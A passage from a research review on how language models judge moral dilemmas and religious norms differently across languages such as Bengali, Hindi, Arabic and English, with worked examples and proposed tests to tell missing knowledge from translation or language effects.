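| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.93 / 0.13 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.91 / 0.88 |

On the Hindi duty questions, Qwen and Gemma scored far below what random guessing would get on evenly split yes-or-no questions, yet they did very well on the Hindi justice questions. OLMo, trained mostly on English, scored 0.90 on the same duty questions. A fault in the Hindi prompt, the translated items or the program that reads the answers seems more likely to explain this pattern than weak Hindi or a distinctive Hindi moral outlook.

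The study sorts differences between languages into five types, with the acronym FAULT:

- Framework misfits: the reasoning relies on an ethical theory that doesn't suit the community. Hindi reasoning, for example, gave more weight to duty than reasoning in most of the other languages.
- Asymmetric judgments: the same scenario gets opposite verdicts.
- Uneven reasoning: the model emphasises different steps, such as identifying who is affected or weighing consequences.
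- Loss of moral signals: words associated with moral values become weaker or less consistent in some languages.
- Tilted values: a value such as care predicts the verdict in one language but not in another.

Of these types, only asymmetric judgments directly concern the verdict. The types describe what changed but not why, so a mistranslated scenario could produce any of them.

The findings about values are not very stable. In the 2025 version, the models were more likely to judge scenarios and actions permissible when these scored higher on care, and this held in all six languages. In the revised version, which used value profiles from native speakers, care did not significantly predict the models' decisions in any language. The models, languages and method all changed between versions, so it is unclear which result would hold more widely.

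### What a search of the training text can show

A model's moral reasoning might repeat passages from its training text. The same researchers checked OLMo 2 32B for this because its training text is open to search. They used an index that finds exact matches between the model's wording and that text. The revised search covered 26,382 English responses, 6,072 Chinese responses to CMoralEval, and 970 responses to UniMoral in five other languages.

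The paper reports little exact copying in any language. On UniMoral, the average density of matching passages ranged from about 0.018 in Hindi to 0.039 in Russian, with English at 0.032. But the search had a density cap of 0.05. If the cap applied to this measure, as seems likely, the search couldn't have detected heavy copying.

The density was about 0.031 for both correct and incorrect answers, so exact copying doesn't seem to explain which answers were right. The study also found that only about 1% of the matching text was in the model's decision, but we can infer very little from this because the decision was just a number and the rest of the response contained several sentences of reasoning.

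The matching pages differed between languages. English responses often matched a textbook on ethical decision-making, a debate about utilitarianism and a Christian blog. Hindi responses matched career advice, Indian news and a court judgment, while Chinese ones matched essay-writing services and articles about video games. Many of these pages have no obvious connection to the dilemmas. According to the paper, a match doesn't mean the page shaped the judgment.

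To test whether a kind of text causes a verdict, researchers would need to remove that text from the training data and retrain the model, as in the experiment that removed facts from Persian training text. A search for matching phrases can't test causation, and it misses a norm that the model learned from a passage but expressed in different words.

### A changed verdict is not always a wrong one

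People disagree about many of these dilemmas, and some may have no single correct answer. A model that blames the host in English and excuses her in Chinese is inconsistent, but neither verdict shows that it lacks knowledge. Li and colleagues compare the models with Reddit users, who are a self-selected group and not an authority on ethics. Ernie's all-English rate of 54.9% is close to the Reddit users' 53.6%, but Ernie could match their rate while disagreeing with them about many individual stories.

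Inconsistency between languages may be acceptable. A model could be adapting to customs that its users share, and Li and colleagues cite research in which bilingual people also judged dilemmas differently in a foreign language. But users usually see only one answer, so they can't tell when the same question in another language would have produced the opposite advice.

Some changed verdicts do contain a clear error. In one scenario from *One Model, Many Morals*, a person explains that they stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. A model called this explanation reasonable in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it called the explanation unreasonable, arguing that the trainer could no longer train effectively and that continuing with her would be pointless. This argument supports stopping, so it contradicts the model's verdict.

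A changed verdict on a religious norm is harder to interpret when the reference label is disputed. If a model switches from Expected to Normal on the loan norm, the second answer is wrong by the mainstream ruling. But if it labels birthday celebrations permissible in one language and forbidden in another, each answer matches a position that some Muslims hold. The model is inconsistent, but it may have learned both positions. A model that gives the same answer in every language may have learned only one position, or may be wrong every time.

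## Does the language of a question tell the model whose religion to assume?

To some extent it does. When models in the Bengali–English study wrongly tied a shared norm to one religion, they mostly chose Islam in Bengali, and one of them mostly chose Christianity in English. A model can make this error even if it has learned the norm well, because the language alone makes some religions more likely answers than others. Language can support a reasonable guess about the asker's religion, but it is a poor guide to which religion teaches a norm.

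### How the language can outweigh what a model knows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, describes this kind of inference:

P(religion | norm, language) ∝ P(norm | religion) × P(religion | language)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how typical the norm is of the religion. The second, called the prior, is how common the religion is in texts in that language.

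Suppose a model has to name one religion for the norm "Avoid harming animals". In this invented example, the norm appears in 40% of texts about Buddhism and 4% of texts about Islam. The last column divides each product by the sum of all four products.

| Religion | Share of Bengali texts on religion | Texts with the norm | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 70% | 4% | 2.80% | 60% |
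| Hinduism | 28% | 5% | 1.40% | 30% |
| Buddhism | 1% | 40% | 0.40% | 9% |
| Christianity | 1% | 4% | 0.04% | 1% |

The model has learned that the norm is ten times as typical of Buddhism as of Islam, but it answers "Islam" because texts about Islam outnumber those about Buddhism 70 to 1. For Buddhism to be more probable than Islam, the norm would have to be more than 70 times as typical of Buddhism. If all four religions were equally common in the texts, the same knowledge would give Buddhism a probability of 75%.

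Now suppose that English texts on religion are 70% Christian, 15% Muslim, 10% Hindu and 5% Buddhist. The probabilities are then 47% for Christianity, 34% for Buddhism, 10% for Islam and 8% for Hinduism, so the model answers "Christianity". The change of language has changed the model's answer without changing its knowledge of the norm.

The models in the Bengali–English study always gave their most likely answer, which exaggerates the effect. A model that assigned Islam a probability of 60% for every shared norm would answer "Islam" every time.

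### Do the models' errors fit this explanation?

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the models associate Bengali with Islam and English with Christianity. The association between Bengali and Islam is well supported. The published percentages imply that Llama named Islam in about 131 of 172 errors on shared norms, Gemma in 83 of 93 and Qwen in about 171 of 299. The norms don't explain this tilt toward Islam, because the researchers recorded a religion of origin even for shared norms, and only 196 of the 777 came from Islam, fewer than the 243 from Buddhism.

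The English half depends almost entirely on Gemma, the smallest model, which named Christianity in about 200 of its 276 errors. The other four models together made about 142 errors in English, naming Islam in 58 and Christianity in 53.

The models' mistakes on specific Buddhist norms suggest that the content of a norm matters as well as the language of the question. When Llama, Gemini and Qwen made these mistakes in Bengali, they most often answered "Hinduism", which shares more ideas with Buddhism than Islam does. If only the language mattered, they should have mostly answered "Islam", as Mistral did.

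Mistral also answered Islam more often for prohibitions. In Bengali, it assigned at least 53 of the 92 Hindu taboos (58%) to Islam, compared with at most 39% of the Hindu norms labelled Expected. It may associate prohibition with Islam. But many religions also share taboos on things like lying or theft, so these taboos give less indication of which religion is meant, and the answer depends more on the model's prior.

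The prompt's wording may add to the problem because it asks for the religion "most associated" with a norm. This could mean the religion that the norm best distinguishes or the one whose followers most often practise it. Under the second reading, the answer should take into account a prior over religions.

Other languages show a similar pattern. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Demidova and colleagues in which models debated religion. Christianity often won in English and Russian, and Islam won in Arabic. Hinduism scored lower in all three languages.

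### What a Bengali speaker's religion is likely to be

Bangladesh had 165.2 million people in 2022, of whom 91.04% were Muslim, 7.95% Hindu, 0.61% Buddhist and 0.30% Christian, according to its census bureau's *Key Findings of Population & Housing Census 2022*. India had 97.2 million Bengali speakers in 2011, according to the Indian census's *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues*. That table doesn't give their religion, but Cultural Atlas' *Bangladeshi Culture* puts the Hindu share of West Bengal, an Indian state bordering Bangladesh, at 70.5%.

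About 68% of Bengali speakers are Muslim and 31% are Hindu, assuming that India's Bengali speakers have the same religious mix as West Bengal and that nearly all the non-Hindus among them are Muslim. This estimate is rough because the two censuses are 11 years apart and not everyone in Bangladesh speaks Bengali as a first language.

In Bengali, Llama named Hinduism in 12% of its errors on shared norms, and Gemma in 4%. These rates are closer to the Hindu share of Bangladesh's population than to the Hindu share of all Bengali speakers. But the models learned from Bengali text whose religious mix is unknown and may differ from that of either population.

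Guessing from language alone would also be unreliable. Assuming that a Bengali speaker is Muslim would be wrong about a third of the time overall, 9% of the time in Bangladesh and at least 70% in West Bengal. The user's country is a much better clue, and a name can be better still. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024) used Bengali sentences that identify a person as Hindu or Muslim only through common names and kinship terms.

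### A sensible guess or a stereotype?

Whether a model should infer a user's religion from their language depends on what the user needs. Someone in Dhaka who asks in Bengali how to word a condolence card probably wants a phrase that suits a Muslim family. A model can reasonably suggest one if it states its assumption and offers an alternative. It would be better to ask about religion when the advice depends heavily on it, as with inheritance or burial.

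A model should not infer a religion from the language of a question when the question is about a religion rather than the user. The teachings of Buddhism are the same whether a student asks about them in Bengali or English. A teaching tool that credits every shared virtue to the majority religion leaves out the other religions that teach it. A moderation tool could instead harm the majority religion. Hossain and colleagues warn that a model that defaults to Islam may also attribute harmful practices to it.

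A model should also revise its guess when the user supplies better information. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models inferred users' demographic groups from stereotyped cues in invented conversations. For several groups, the inference persisted even after the user claimed a different identity. Adjusting the model's internal representation towards the stated identity largely corrected this. These results concern stereotyped cues in general, so they apply to the choice of language only by analogy.

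More direct evidence comes from Bengali. Hossain and colleagues describe a study in which Wasi and colleagues asked chatbots to write in the variety of Bengali associated with Muslims or with Hindus. When the prompt specified the variety, accuracy was 75–85% for the Muslim one and 55–70% for the Hindu one. If the chatbots favored the Muslim variety even when told which to use, that is hard to defend as a guess about the user, but they may just have been worse at writing the Hindu variety.

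Prompts that ask for diversity also did little to change the stories about Indian families in the study by Seth and colleagues. They reduced the Hindu share in only one of the four states, Odisha, where the new stories were mostly about tribal rituals and seldom about Muslims. A guess in proportion to the population would have included some Muslims.

The direction of a bias can also vary within one language. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) tested small models trained to rate the sentiment of Bengali text. About 61% gave more positive ratings to sentences about Muslims, and 24% to sentences about Hindus. These models do a much simpler job than a chatbot, but the results show that using Bengali doesn't by itself determine which religion a model favours.

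Little is known about how people react to such guesses. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalised models affect users, but its prompts told the models not to speculate about users' attributes.

### Do models match local opinion on religion?

If models could reliably infer whose views to assume from the language of a question, asking in the local language should bring their answers closer to local opinion. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Gap* using Pew Research Center surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. These included India, with questions in English and Hindi, but not Bangladesh.

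For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer and compared these with the shares of people who chose them. Their percentages come from a supporting measure called representativeness. For a question with *N* ordered answers, it is:

score = 1 − *W* ÷ (*N* − 1)

*W* measures how far probability has to move along the scale, in steps, to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, and the survey shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The running totals differ by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.08, which add up to a *W* of 0.58, so the score is 1 − 0.58 ÷ 3 = 81%. A model that gave every answer 25% would score 83%, so a model can score high with little information about local opinion.

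GPT-4o mini scored 90.2% on questions that mentioned religion and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.9%, compared with 95.2% and 94.6% on other questions. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail to represent religious views, but their more detailed results weaken this claim:

| Type of question | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2 | 94.6 |
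| Other non-religious | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| Demographic | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| Religion | 90.2 | 89.9 |

The figures for "other questions" are identical to those for government and politics, the best category for both models. They can't be averages over all non-religious questions, because the remaining two categories scored lower. Religion wasn't the worst category for either model. On the paper's two primary measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, Gemini's answers were slightly closer to public opinion on religious questions than on non-religious ones.

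The paper's evidence about minorities comes from a different test. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini flattering and unflattering scenarios about Indian religious groups and had it choose the more plausible ones. They converted its choices into chess-style ratings, then subtracted each group's rating for flattering scenarios from its rating for unflattering ones. The difference was +28.9 for Shia Muslims, +23.3 for Sunni Muslims, +16.8 for Jains and +16.5 for Parsis, but −13.0 for Hindus.

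This suggests a bias against some minorities but not all, because Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0) also scored well. The differences are modest too, since a 29-point lead on the Elo scale used in chess corresponds to winning about 54% of the time.

Asking in the local language improved the Jensen–Shannon figures but hardly changed the Hellinger ones. Both measures run from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The table gives the English result first.

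| Model and local language | Jensen–Shannon | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sinhala (Sri Lanka) | 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Chinese (Taiwan) | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, Korean (South Korea) | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |

Poor translation probably doesn't explain the small gains, because people translated the questions and agreed well with one another (kappa 0.82). Adding a line such as "You are a citizen of [country]" also moved the answers towards the survey results, much as naming Iran helped models recognise Iranian taboos. The models seem to have some information about local opinion that the language of the question alone doesn't bring out.

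### Changing the language does not reproduce a country's values

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, made a broader comparison with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, in which people rate how justifiable various acts are from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They put 13 of the items to GPT-4o mini in the languages of each country's survey, including Bengali for Bangladesh, and averaged ten answers per item. Where a survey had used several languages, they weighted the model's answers accordingly.

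GPT-4o mini's answers varied with the language of the question, but this variation did not reproduce the differences between countries. Its answers matched English-speaking and Western European countries best. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was also smaller in its answers than in the surveys, mostly because its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed near Western values in every language.

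Other subjects followed different patterns. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery more strongly than people did in nearly every country. On political violence, which people in all the countries largely reject, its answers varied more between countries than the survey results did.

Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and Morocco all used Arabic questionnaires, and the prompts didn't name a country, so the model couldn't reproduce differences between them. A shared language can't explain why Western and non-Western countries moved closer together, since most of those pairs have different languages. The study covers a single small model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

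### When the model assumes no religion

The prompts in the Bengali–English study offered four religions and no option for "none". Without such a fixed list, models answering in English often leave religion out. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models describe people without specifying their religion. The models mostly described them as Christian or unaffiliated, and seldom or never as Hindu, Jewish or Muslim.

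In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 150 everyday questions, such as how to forgive someone or save a marriage. An AI judge scored each answer 1 if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.084, so only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion.

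That figure isn't typical of all such questions, because the researchers kept only the 150 of their 343 questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models. To find these, they asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The respondents' average rating was only about 3 out of 5, or "maybe", and they were judging a conversation between two ordinary people, not advice from an AI.

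The judge may also have missed some mentions. In one answer, GPT-5.4 suggested that a user who regretted the past year's mistakes talk to a "spiritual advisor". The paper presents this answer as having no religious content.

Wingate and colleagues suggest that the omissions may come from training that favours secular, therapeutic or procedural advice, rather than from hostility to religion. That would also give the model a prior, that the most likely user has no religion or doesn't want to hear about it. This prior is easy to override, since a single line identifying the user as a believer greatly changed the advice in Kadous and colleagues' test of seven religious traditions. It is unknown whether asking in Bengali would also make a model more likely to mention religion, because Wingate and colleagues translated the non-English questions into English.

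## Which tests separate missing knowledge from a language effect?

Accuracy scores in two languages can't show why a model mislabels a norm, because several causes can produce the same scores. Comparing the model's answers in the two languages norm by norm rules out some of these causes and requires only the replies already collected. Researchers can then change one thing at a time, such as the prompt's wording, the language of part of it, or the information in it, and see whether the answer changes.

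### Comparing answers norm by norm

Suppose a model labels 1,000 norms in English and in Bengali and gets 30% wrong in each language. If errors in one language are unrelated to errors in the other, the model will miss about 90 norms in both (0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000):

| Unrelated errors | Right in Bengali | Wrong in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 490 | 210 |
| Wrong in English | 210 | 90 |

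If the errors coincide, it will miss the same 300 norms in both:

| Coinciding errors | Right in Bengali | Wrong in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 700 | 0 |
| Wrong in English | 0 | 300 |

Accuracy is 70% throughout, but missing knowledge could explain all the errors in the second case and at most 90 norms in the first.

Kappa, the measure of annotator agreement, can express this difference as one number. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the mistakes of image-recognition programs with those of people. Observed agreement is the share of items that both got right or both got wrong. For the unrelated errors, it is 0.58, the same as chance agreement (0.7² + 0.3²), so kappa is 0. For the coinciding errors, observed agreement and kappa are both 1. If the model missed 200 norms in both languages, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. For comparison, *LAION-C*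 (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for image-recognition programs and people.

Kappa is misleading when accuracy differs a lot between the languages, because the difference limits how high kappa can be, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains. If a model misjudges 10% of the norms in English and 40% in Bengali, kappa can't exceed 0.29, even if every English error recurs in Bengali. Researchers should therefore also report the share of English errors that recur in the other language.

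Correcting for chance also changes how to read the Bengali–English study's results. Llama's error rates on the Normal norms were 90% and 91.8% in the two languages, so it must have missed at least 81.8% of these norms in both. But unrelated errors at those rates would overlap on 82.6% of the norms (0.90 × 0.918). The overlap therefore shows that Llama fails on the label Normal in both languages, but it doesn't show that particular norms are hard for it.

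Persistence also requires the same wrong label in both languages. If the reference label is Normal, a model that answers Taboo in Bengali and Expected in English has made two contradictory errors. Because there are two wrong labels to choose from, random guesses would match on about half of the norms a model gets wrong in both languages. A much higher match rate points to a false belief, a steady preference for one label or a wrong reference label. We would expect a rate near half from a model that doesn't know the rule and guesses.

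### How often answers change within one language

Models also change their answers when the language stays the same. Piratla and colleagues measured this for factual questions by asking each one ten times per language. A test of norms needs to include reworded questions as well as repeated ones, because every translation also changes the wording. No study of religious norms appears to have measured how much answers vary within one language, so the following design is a proposal.

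The researcher writes two equivalent versions of each norm in each language, such as "Avoid charging extra money on top of the loaned amount" and "Do not make a borrower repay more than you lent". Suppose the model's label differs between the two English versions for 8% of the norms, and between the two Bengali versions for 16%. If language had no effect of its own, the label would differ between an English and a Bengali version for about 12%, the average of those two rates. If it actually differs for 25%, language accounts for about 13 percentage points. Each rate has to compare the same number of versions, because with more versions the labels have more chances to differ.

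Repeating each question also lets researchers test individual norms, because random variation doesn't change which label is most likely. By Piratla and colleagues' formula, a model that gives one of three labels in 95% of its English attempts should still give that label in at least 76% of its Bengali attempts if its confidence parameter is half as large in Bengali. So random variation can't explain why a model labels a norm Expected in 95% of English attempts but Normal in 90% of Bengali ones.

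### Norms that are harder in only one language

Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, has a more formal version of the item-by-item comparison. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder in one language than in another for equally able test-takers. The simplest model of this kind gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*b* − θ))

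A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method with language models as the test-takers. They tested 102 models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions in seven languages, covering subjects such as medicine and the humanities.

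A language can make every item harder, so the researchers first had to align the difficulty scales. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors and measured the other items against them. If the anchors are 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English and another item is 2.0 units harder, then 1.2 units of that difference are specific to the item.

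Significant shifts from English appeared in 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the other questions. The average shift in mathematics was 1.14 units, enough to change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 24% or 76%. Swahili had the highest rates, with 63% in mathematics (tied with Telugu) and 69% on the other questions.

Dhar and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the affected items. Translation plausibly explains some of the shifts, since *Mind the Gap... or Not?* found translation errors in the same mathematics problems. But a shift shows only that an item behaves differently, and an unfamiliar name could cause one too. All the models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

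Neither test contained religious norms, but difficulty rankings agreed less across languages in subjects such as business and the humanities than in science and medicine. This is a reason to expect many shifts in a norm test.

Applying the method to norms would require far more models than the five in the Bengali–English study. Each reference label would also need a separate analysis, because Qwen answered "Expected" much more often in English. That alone would make norms labelled "Expected" look easier in English and those labelled "Normal" look harder.

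Even then, the method wouldn't detect missing knowledge. A norm that is equally hard in both languages shows no shift. If Bengali makes all the norms harder by the same amount, the method doesn't show that either, because the anchors become harder too. The method is best at finding norms to check for translation errors.

### Changing the language of one part of the prompt

The prompt in a norm test has three parts whose language can be varied separately: the instructions with their definitions, the norm, and the labels. The Bengali–English study changed all three together. A better design would test all eight combinations of the two languages, though this is also only a proposal for religious norms. The effect of the norm's language would then be the average difference across the four pairs of prompts that differ only in that part. Li and colleagues similarly crossed the language of a story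 with the language of reasoning.

Research on other tasks suggests that the language of the instructions matters least. *INCLUDE* (2024), a test of regional knowledge, found that this language mainly affected the format and consistency of models' output, with no apparent effect on their regional knowledge. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), models that graded text in languages such as Spanish and Basque did at least as well with English instructions. Norm labels may be more sensitive to the language of the instructions, because the instructions define the fine distinction between Expected and Normal.

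*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) separates the language of the question from the language of the answers when models choose the better of two answers. A similar test for norms would change only the language of the labels. If a model answers with the Bengali word for "Normal" but switches to "Expected" when the three labels are in English, the label words are affecting its answer, and it may know the ruling equally well in both cases.

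### Swapping one word across languages and dialects

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, June 2026) tests for anti-Muslim bias by varying both the language of a prompt and a single word in it. Each of its 1,200 prompts has five versions, which differ only in whether they describe someone as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Bilingual translators put 400 of the prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and the Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi dialects, and a second person edited each translation. The paper calls its results illustrative placeholders, so it offers only a design so far.

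The design separates bias that depends on the language or dialect from bias that appears in all of them. Suppose a model completes 20% of English prompts about Muslims with violence and 10% of those about Christians, a difference of 10 points. If the figures in Egyptian Arabic are 35% and 12%, the difference is 23 points, so the dialect has added 13. If the difference were 10 points in every variety, the bias would not depend on the language. A translation error that affects the Muslim and Christian versions of a prompt equally cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

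A norm test could use the same design by changing only the name of the religion. The correct label may change with the religion, so experts would have to label each version. The comparison is simplest for norms with the same label in both religions, such as "Help the poor". If a model labels that norm correctly for Islam and Hinduism in English but only for Islam in Bengali, the translation of the norm is unlikely to have caused the error, because the Bengali sentence is the same for both religions.

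Dialects could provide another test. If a model gives a ruling correctly in Modern Standard Arabic but gets it wrong in Egyptian Arabic, missing knowledge doesn't explain the error, because the model can already produce the ruling in Arabic.

### Supplying the ruling

The most direct test for missing knowledge is to supply the knowledge in the prompt and see whether the answer improves. For the loan norm, a researcher could add "Islamic law forbids a lender to charge interest on a loan". As controls, adding an unrelated ruling of similar length would test whether any religious text improves the answer, and adding a false ruling would test whether the model just copies what it reads. No study appears to have used all these conditions on religious norms in two languages.

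If the model still gives the wrong label when given the ruling, missing knowledge is probably not the main cause. The model may have misread the norm, favoured one label or distinguished Expected from Normal differently from the test's makers. Giving it worked examples is not a substitute for giving it the ruling, and such examples barely helped most models in *IslamicLegalBench*.

Supplying the ruling can correct a model that never learned it or one that learned it but couldn't retrieve it. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can first ask the model to work through other languages, as Diskind and colleagues did with factual questions. They added no outside information or training, so a fact that reliably appears this way must already have been in the model. If working through Arabic recovers the ban on interest, the model had originally failed to retrieve it. If only the supplied ruling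 helps, a knowledge gap is more likely.

### What retrieval and fine-tuning changed

The closest published evidence comes from programs that look up religious texts and add them to the prompt. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* tested this on 3,810 short-answer questions, each in Arabic and English. Three of the models also had fine-tuning (further training) on 25,000 examples of reasoning from Islamic texts, followed by reinforcement learning, in which another AI model scored their answers.

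In the retrieval stage, a program found the five Qur'an verses closest to the question and added them to the prompt. In the agentic version, the model ran its own searches and could read further verses before answering. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Arabic first. Each row's setup adds to the one above.

| Stage | ALLaM 7B | Fanar 9B | Qwen3 4B | Fanar 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
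| Original model | 42.7 / 32.8 | 34.5 / 36.3 | 15.8 / 27.9 | 50.4 / 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 45.2 / 31.4 | 40.8 / 32.1 | 25.9 / 35.2 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.9 / 35.2 | 42.9 / 33.5 | 27.4 / 34.3 | – |
| Retrieval | 46.4 / 35.1 | 47.9 / 34.5 | 35.2 / 42.5 | 52.5 / 50.5 |
| Agentic retrieval | – | – | 49.6 / 48.2 | 54.4 / 60.2 |

Retrieving verses raised Qwen's scores by about 8 points in both Arabic and English, which suggests that it lacked some of the information in both languages. Its Arabic score stayed about 7 points below its English score, so the verses did not remove whatever made Arabic harder for it. ALLaM gained 2.5 points in Arabic and nothing in English.

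Small gains like ALLaM's may not reflect real improvement. The paper lists the unmodified Fanar 27B at 48.2% in Arabic in one table and 50.4% in another, so a difference of about 2 points can arise without any intervention.

The paper credits agentic retrieval with reducing the gap between languages, but this was true for Qwen and not for Fanar 27B. Qwen's scores ended up nearly equal, while Fanar 27B went from being 2 points better in Arabic to nearly 6 points better in English. Part of the improvement came from answering more often. Of 36 questions that Qwen got right only with agentic retrieval, it had left 24 unanswered with ordinary retrieval and answered 12 incorrectly.

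If a model still answers wrongly after retrieval, that doesn't prove it already had the fact, because the retrieval program may have found the wrong verses. On a separate test of searching the Qur'an, the program scored 0.138 out of 1 for ranking relevant verses among its top five. Many of the answers may also be missing from the Qur'an, since 44% of the questions concern inheritance law or jurisprudence, which also rely on hadith and legal scholarship. Putting the exact ruling in the prompt would avoid both problems.

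Fine-tuning raised the scores of Fanar 9B and ALLaM in Arabic but lowered them in English, while Qwen improved in both languages. If the training examples were in Arabic, this would suggest that what Fanar 9B and ALLaM learned did not carry over to English. But the paper describes the examples as Arabic in some places and as bilingual in another.

*Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026) reports a larger gain on 1,000 Arabic questions about meaning in the Qur'an and hadith. Fanar's score rose by more than 30% to 89% when the prompt included entries from the dictionary, and adding worked examples did not improve it further. The missing information was partly the historical meaning of Arabic words, so it counts as both religious and linguistic knowledge.

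These are mostly small models. Gemini 3 Flash answered nearly all of the multiple-choice questions in *IslamicMMLU* correctly without retrieval, so strong models probably gain less from looking up common rulings.

### Teaching a fact in one language and testing it in another

It is hard to know what text a model was trained on, so some researchers train models on invented facts. Lasik and colleagues invented 400 people with Polish names, each with a date of birth, a date of death and a home city. They trained models on all these people in English and on half of them in a second language too, then asked about the other half in that second language. Every model had learned the facts in English, so errors in the second language point to a failure to transfer them between languages.

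Llama 8B had the best score, 46.8% in French. It scored 46.1% in Italian, 27.9% in Polish, 26.6% in Chinese and 14.9% in Japanese. Further training on general Polish text before the experiment raised its Polish score to 42.4%. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added invented facts while training models from scratch. One fact was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each of 2,048 facts appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language, and the researchers fitted this equation to the English results:

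accuracy in English = *a* + *b*₁ × (English appearances) + *b*₂ × (Arabic appearances)

The ratio *b*₂ ÷ *b*₁ compares the effect of a fact appearing in Arabic with the effect of it appearing in English. Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion. At 0.9%, about 110 appearances in one language have the same effect as one in the other.

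To find what blocks knowledge transfer between languages, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that shared no word fragments. Knowledge didn't transfer between the copies, even though their grammar and culture were identical. When each matching pair of fragments was forced to share half of its internal representation, measured transfer rose to 82.7%. Separate vocabularies are therefore enough to block transfer, at least in small models without later training.

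Lasik and colleagues probably found more transfer because French and Italian share an alphabet with English, and because training on information about half the people in both languages may have taught the models to connect the languages.

These tests can also overstate transfer if the wrong options are too easy to rule out. In the experiment by Oji and colleagues, the share of Persian-related facts that carried over from English rose from 25% to 55% when the wrong options were chosen at random, because a Persian name was often enough to suggest an Iranian city. In a norm test, a model could similarly choose "Expected" just because the norm contains the word "avoid", so the test should also include norms where avoiding something is wrong.

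No study appears to have taught models invented norms. A researcher could make up a religious community, teach a model its rules in English, and test the model in Bengali with the three labels. Because the rules would be invented, the model would not have seen them before and no rulings would be disputed. The results would show how well norms transfer between languages, but not which real norms a model doesn't know.

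### What each cause predicts

The table shows what to expect when a model has mislabelled a norm in at least one language. "Opposite norm" means a version that recommends what the original forbids, or forbids what it recommends.

| Cause | Same norm in both languages | Reworded in the same language | Opposite norm | Recall through other languages | Ruling supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Wrong in both, unless a guess is right | Label may change | Often wrong | No reliable help | Corrected in both |
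| Access failure | Wrong in one | Usually still wrong | Often wrong in that language | Corrected | Corrected |
| Translation artifact | Wrong in one | Corrected by a sound new translation | Right if the translation is sound | Little help | May stay wrong |
| Random variation | Differs between attempts | Differs between attempts | Differs between attempts | May help, as repeats do | May become steadier |
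| Response bias | Depends on the bias in each language | Same label | Same label as the original | Little help | May stay wrong |
| Unclear labels | Often the same wrong label | Label may change | Often right if the act is taboo | Little help | May stay wrong |
| Wrong reference label | Same label, marked wrong | Same label, marked wrong | Depends on its reference label | No change | Still marked wrong |

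Several causes can produce the same result on a single test. An access failure and a translation artifact both produce an error in one language, and testing a new translation is the simplest way to tell them apart. In a study of one language, supplying the ruling corrects both a knowledge gap and an access failure, so it doesn't distinguish them. Unclear labels and a wrong reference label can both make a model look consistently wrong, so only informed people can tell which is the problem. They will disagree with one another if the label is unclear, but mostly agree on a different label if it is wrong.

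Suppose a model labels the loan norm Expected in English and Normal in Bengali. The researcher could run the tests in this order, with invented results:

1. In ten attempts per language, the model answers Expected ten times in English and Normal nine times in Bengali. Random variation is an unlikely cause.
2. A scholar writes the norm afresh in Bengali, and the model still answers Normal. A translation artifact is unlikely.
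3. For "Charge extra money on top of the loaned amount", the model answers Taboo in English, so its earlier answer was not just a habit of choosing "Expected". In Bengali it answers Normal again. It either can't recall the ban in Bengali or favours the Bengali word for "Normal".
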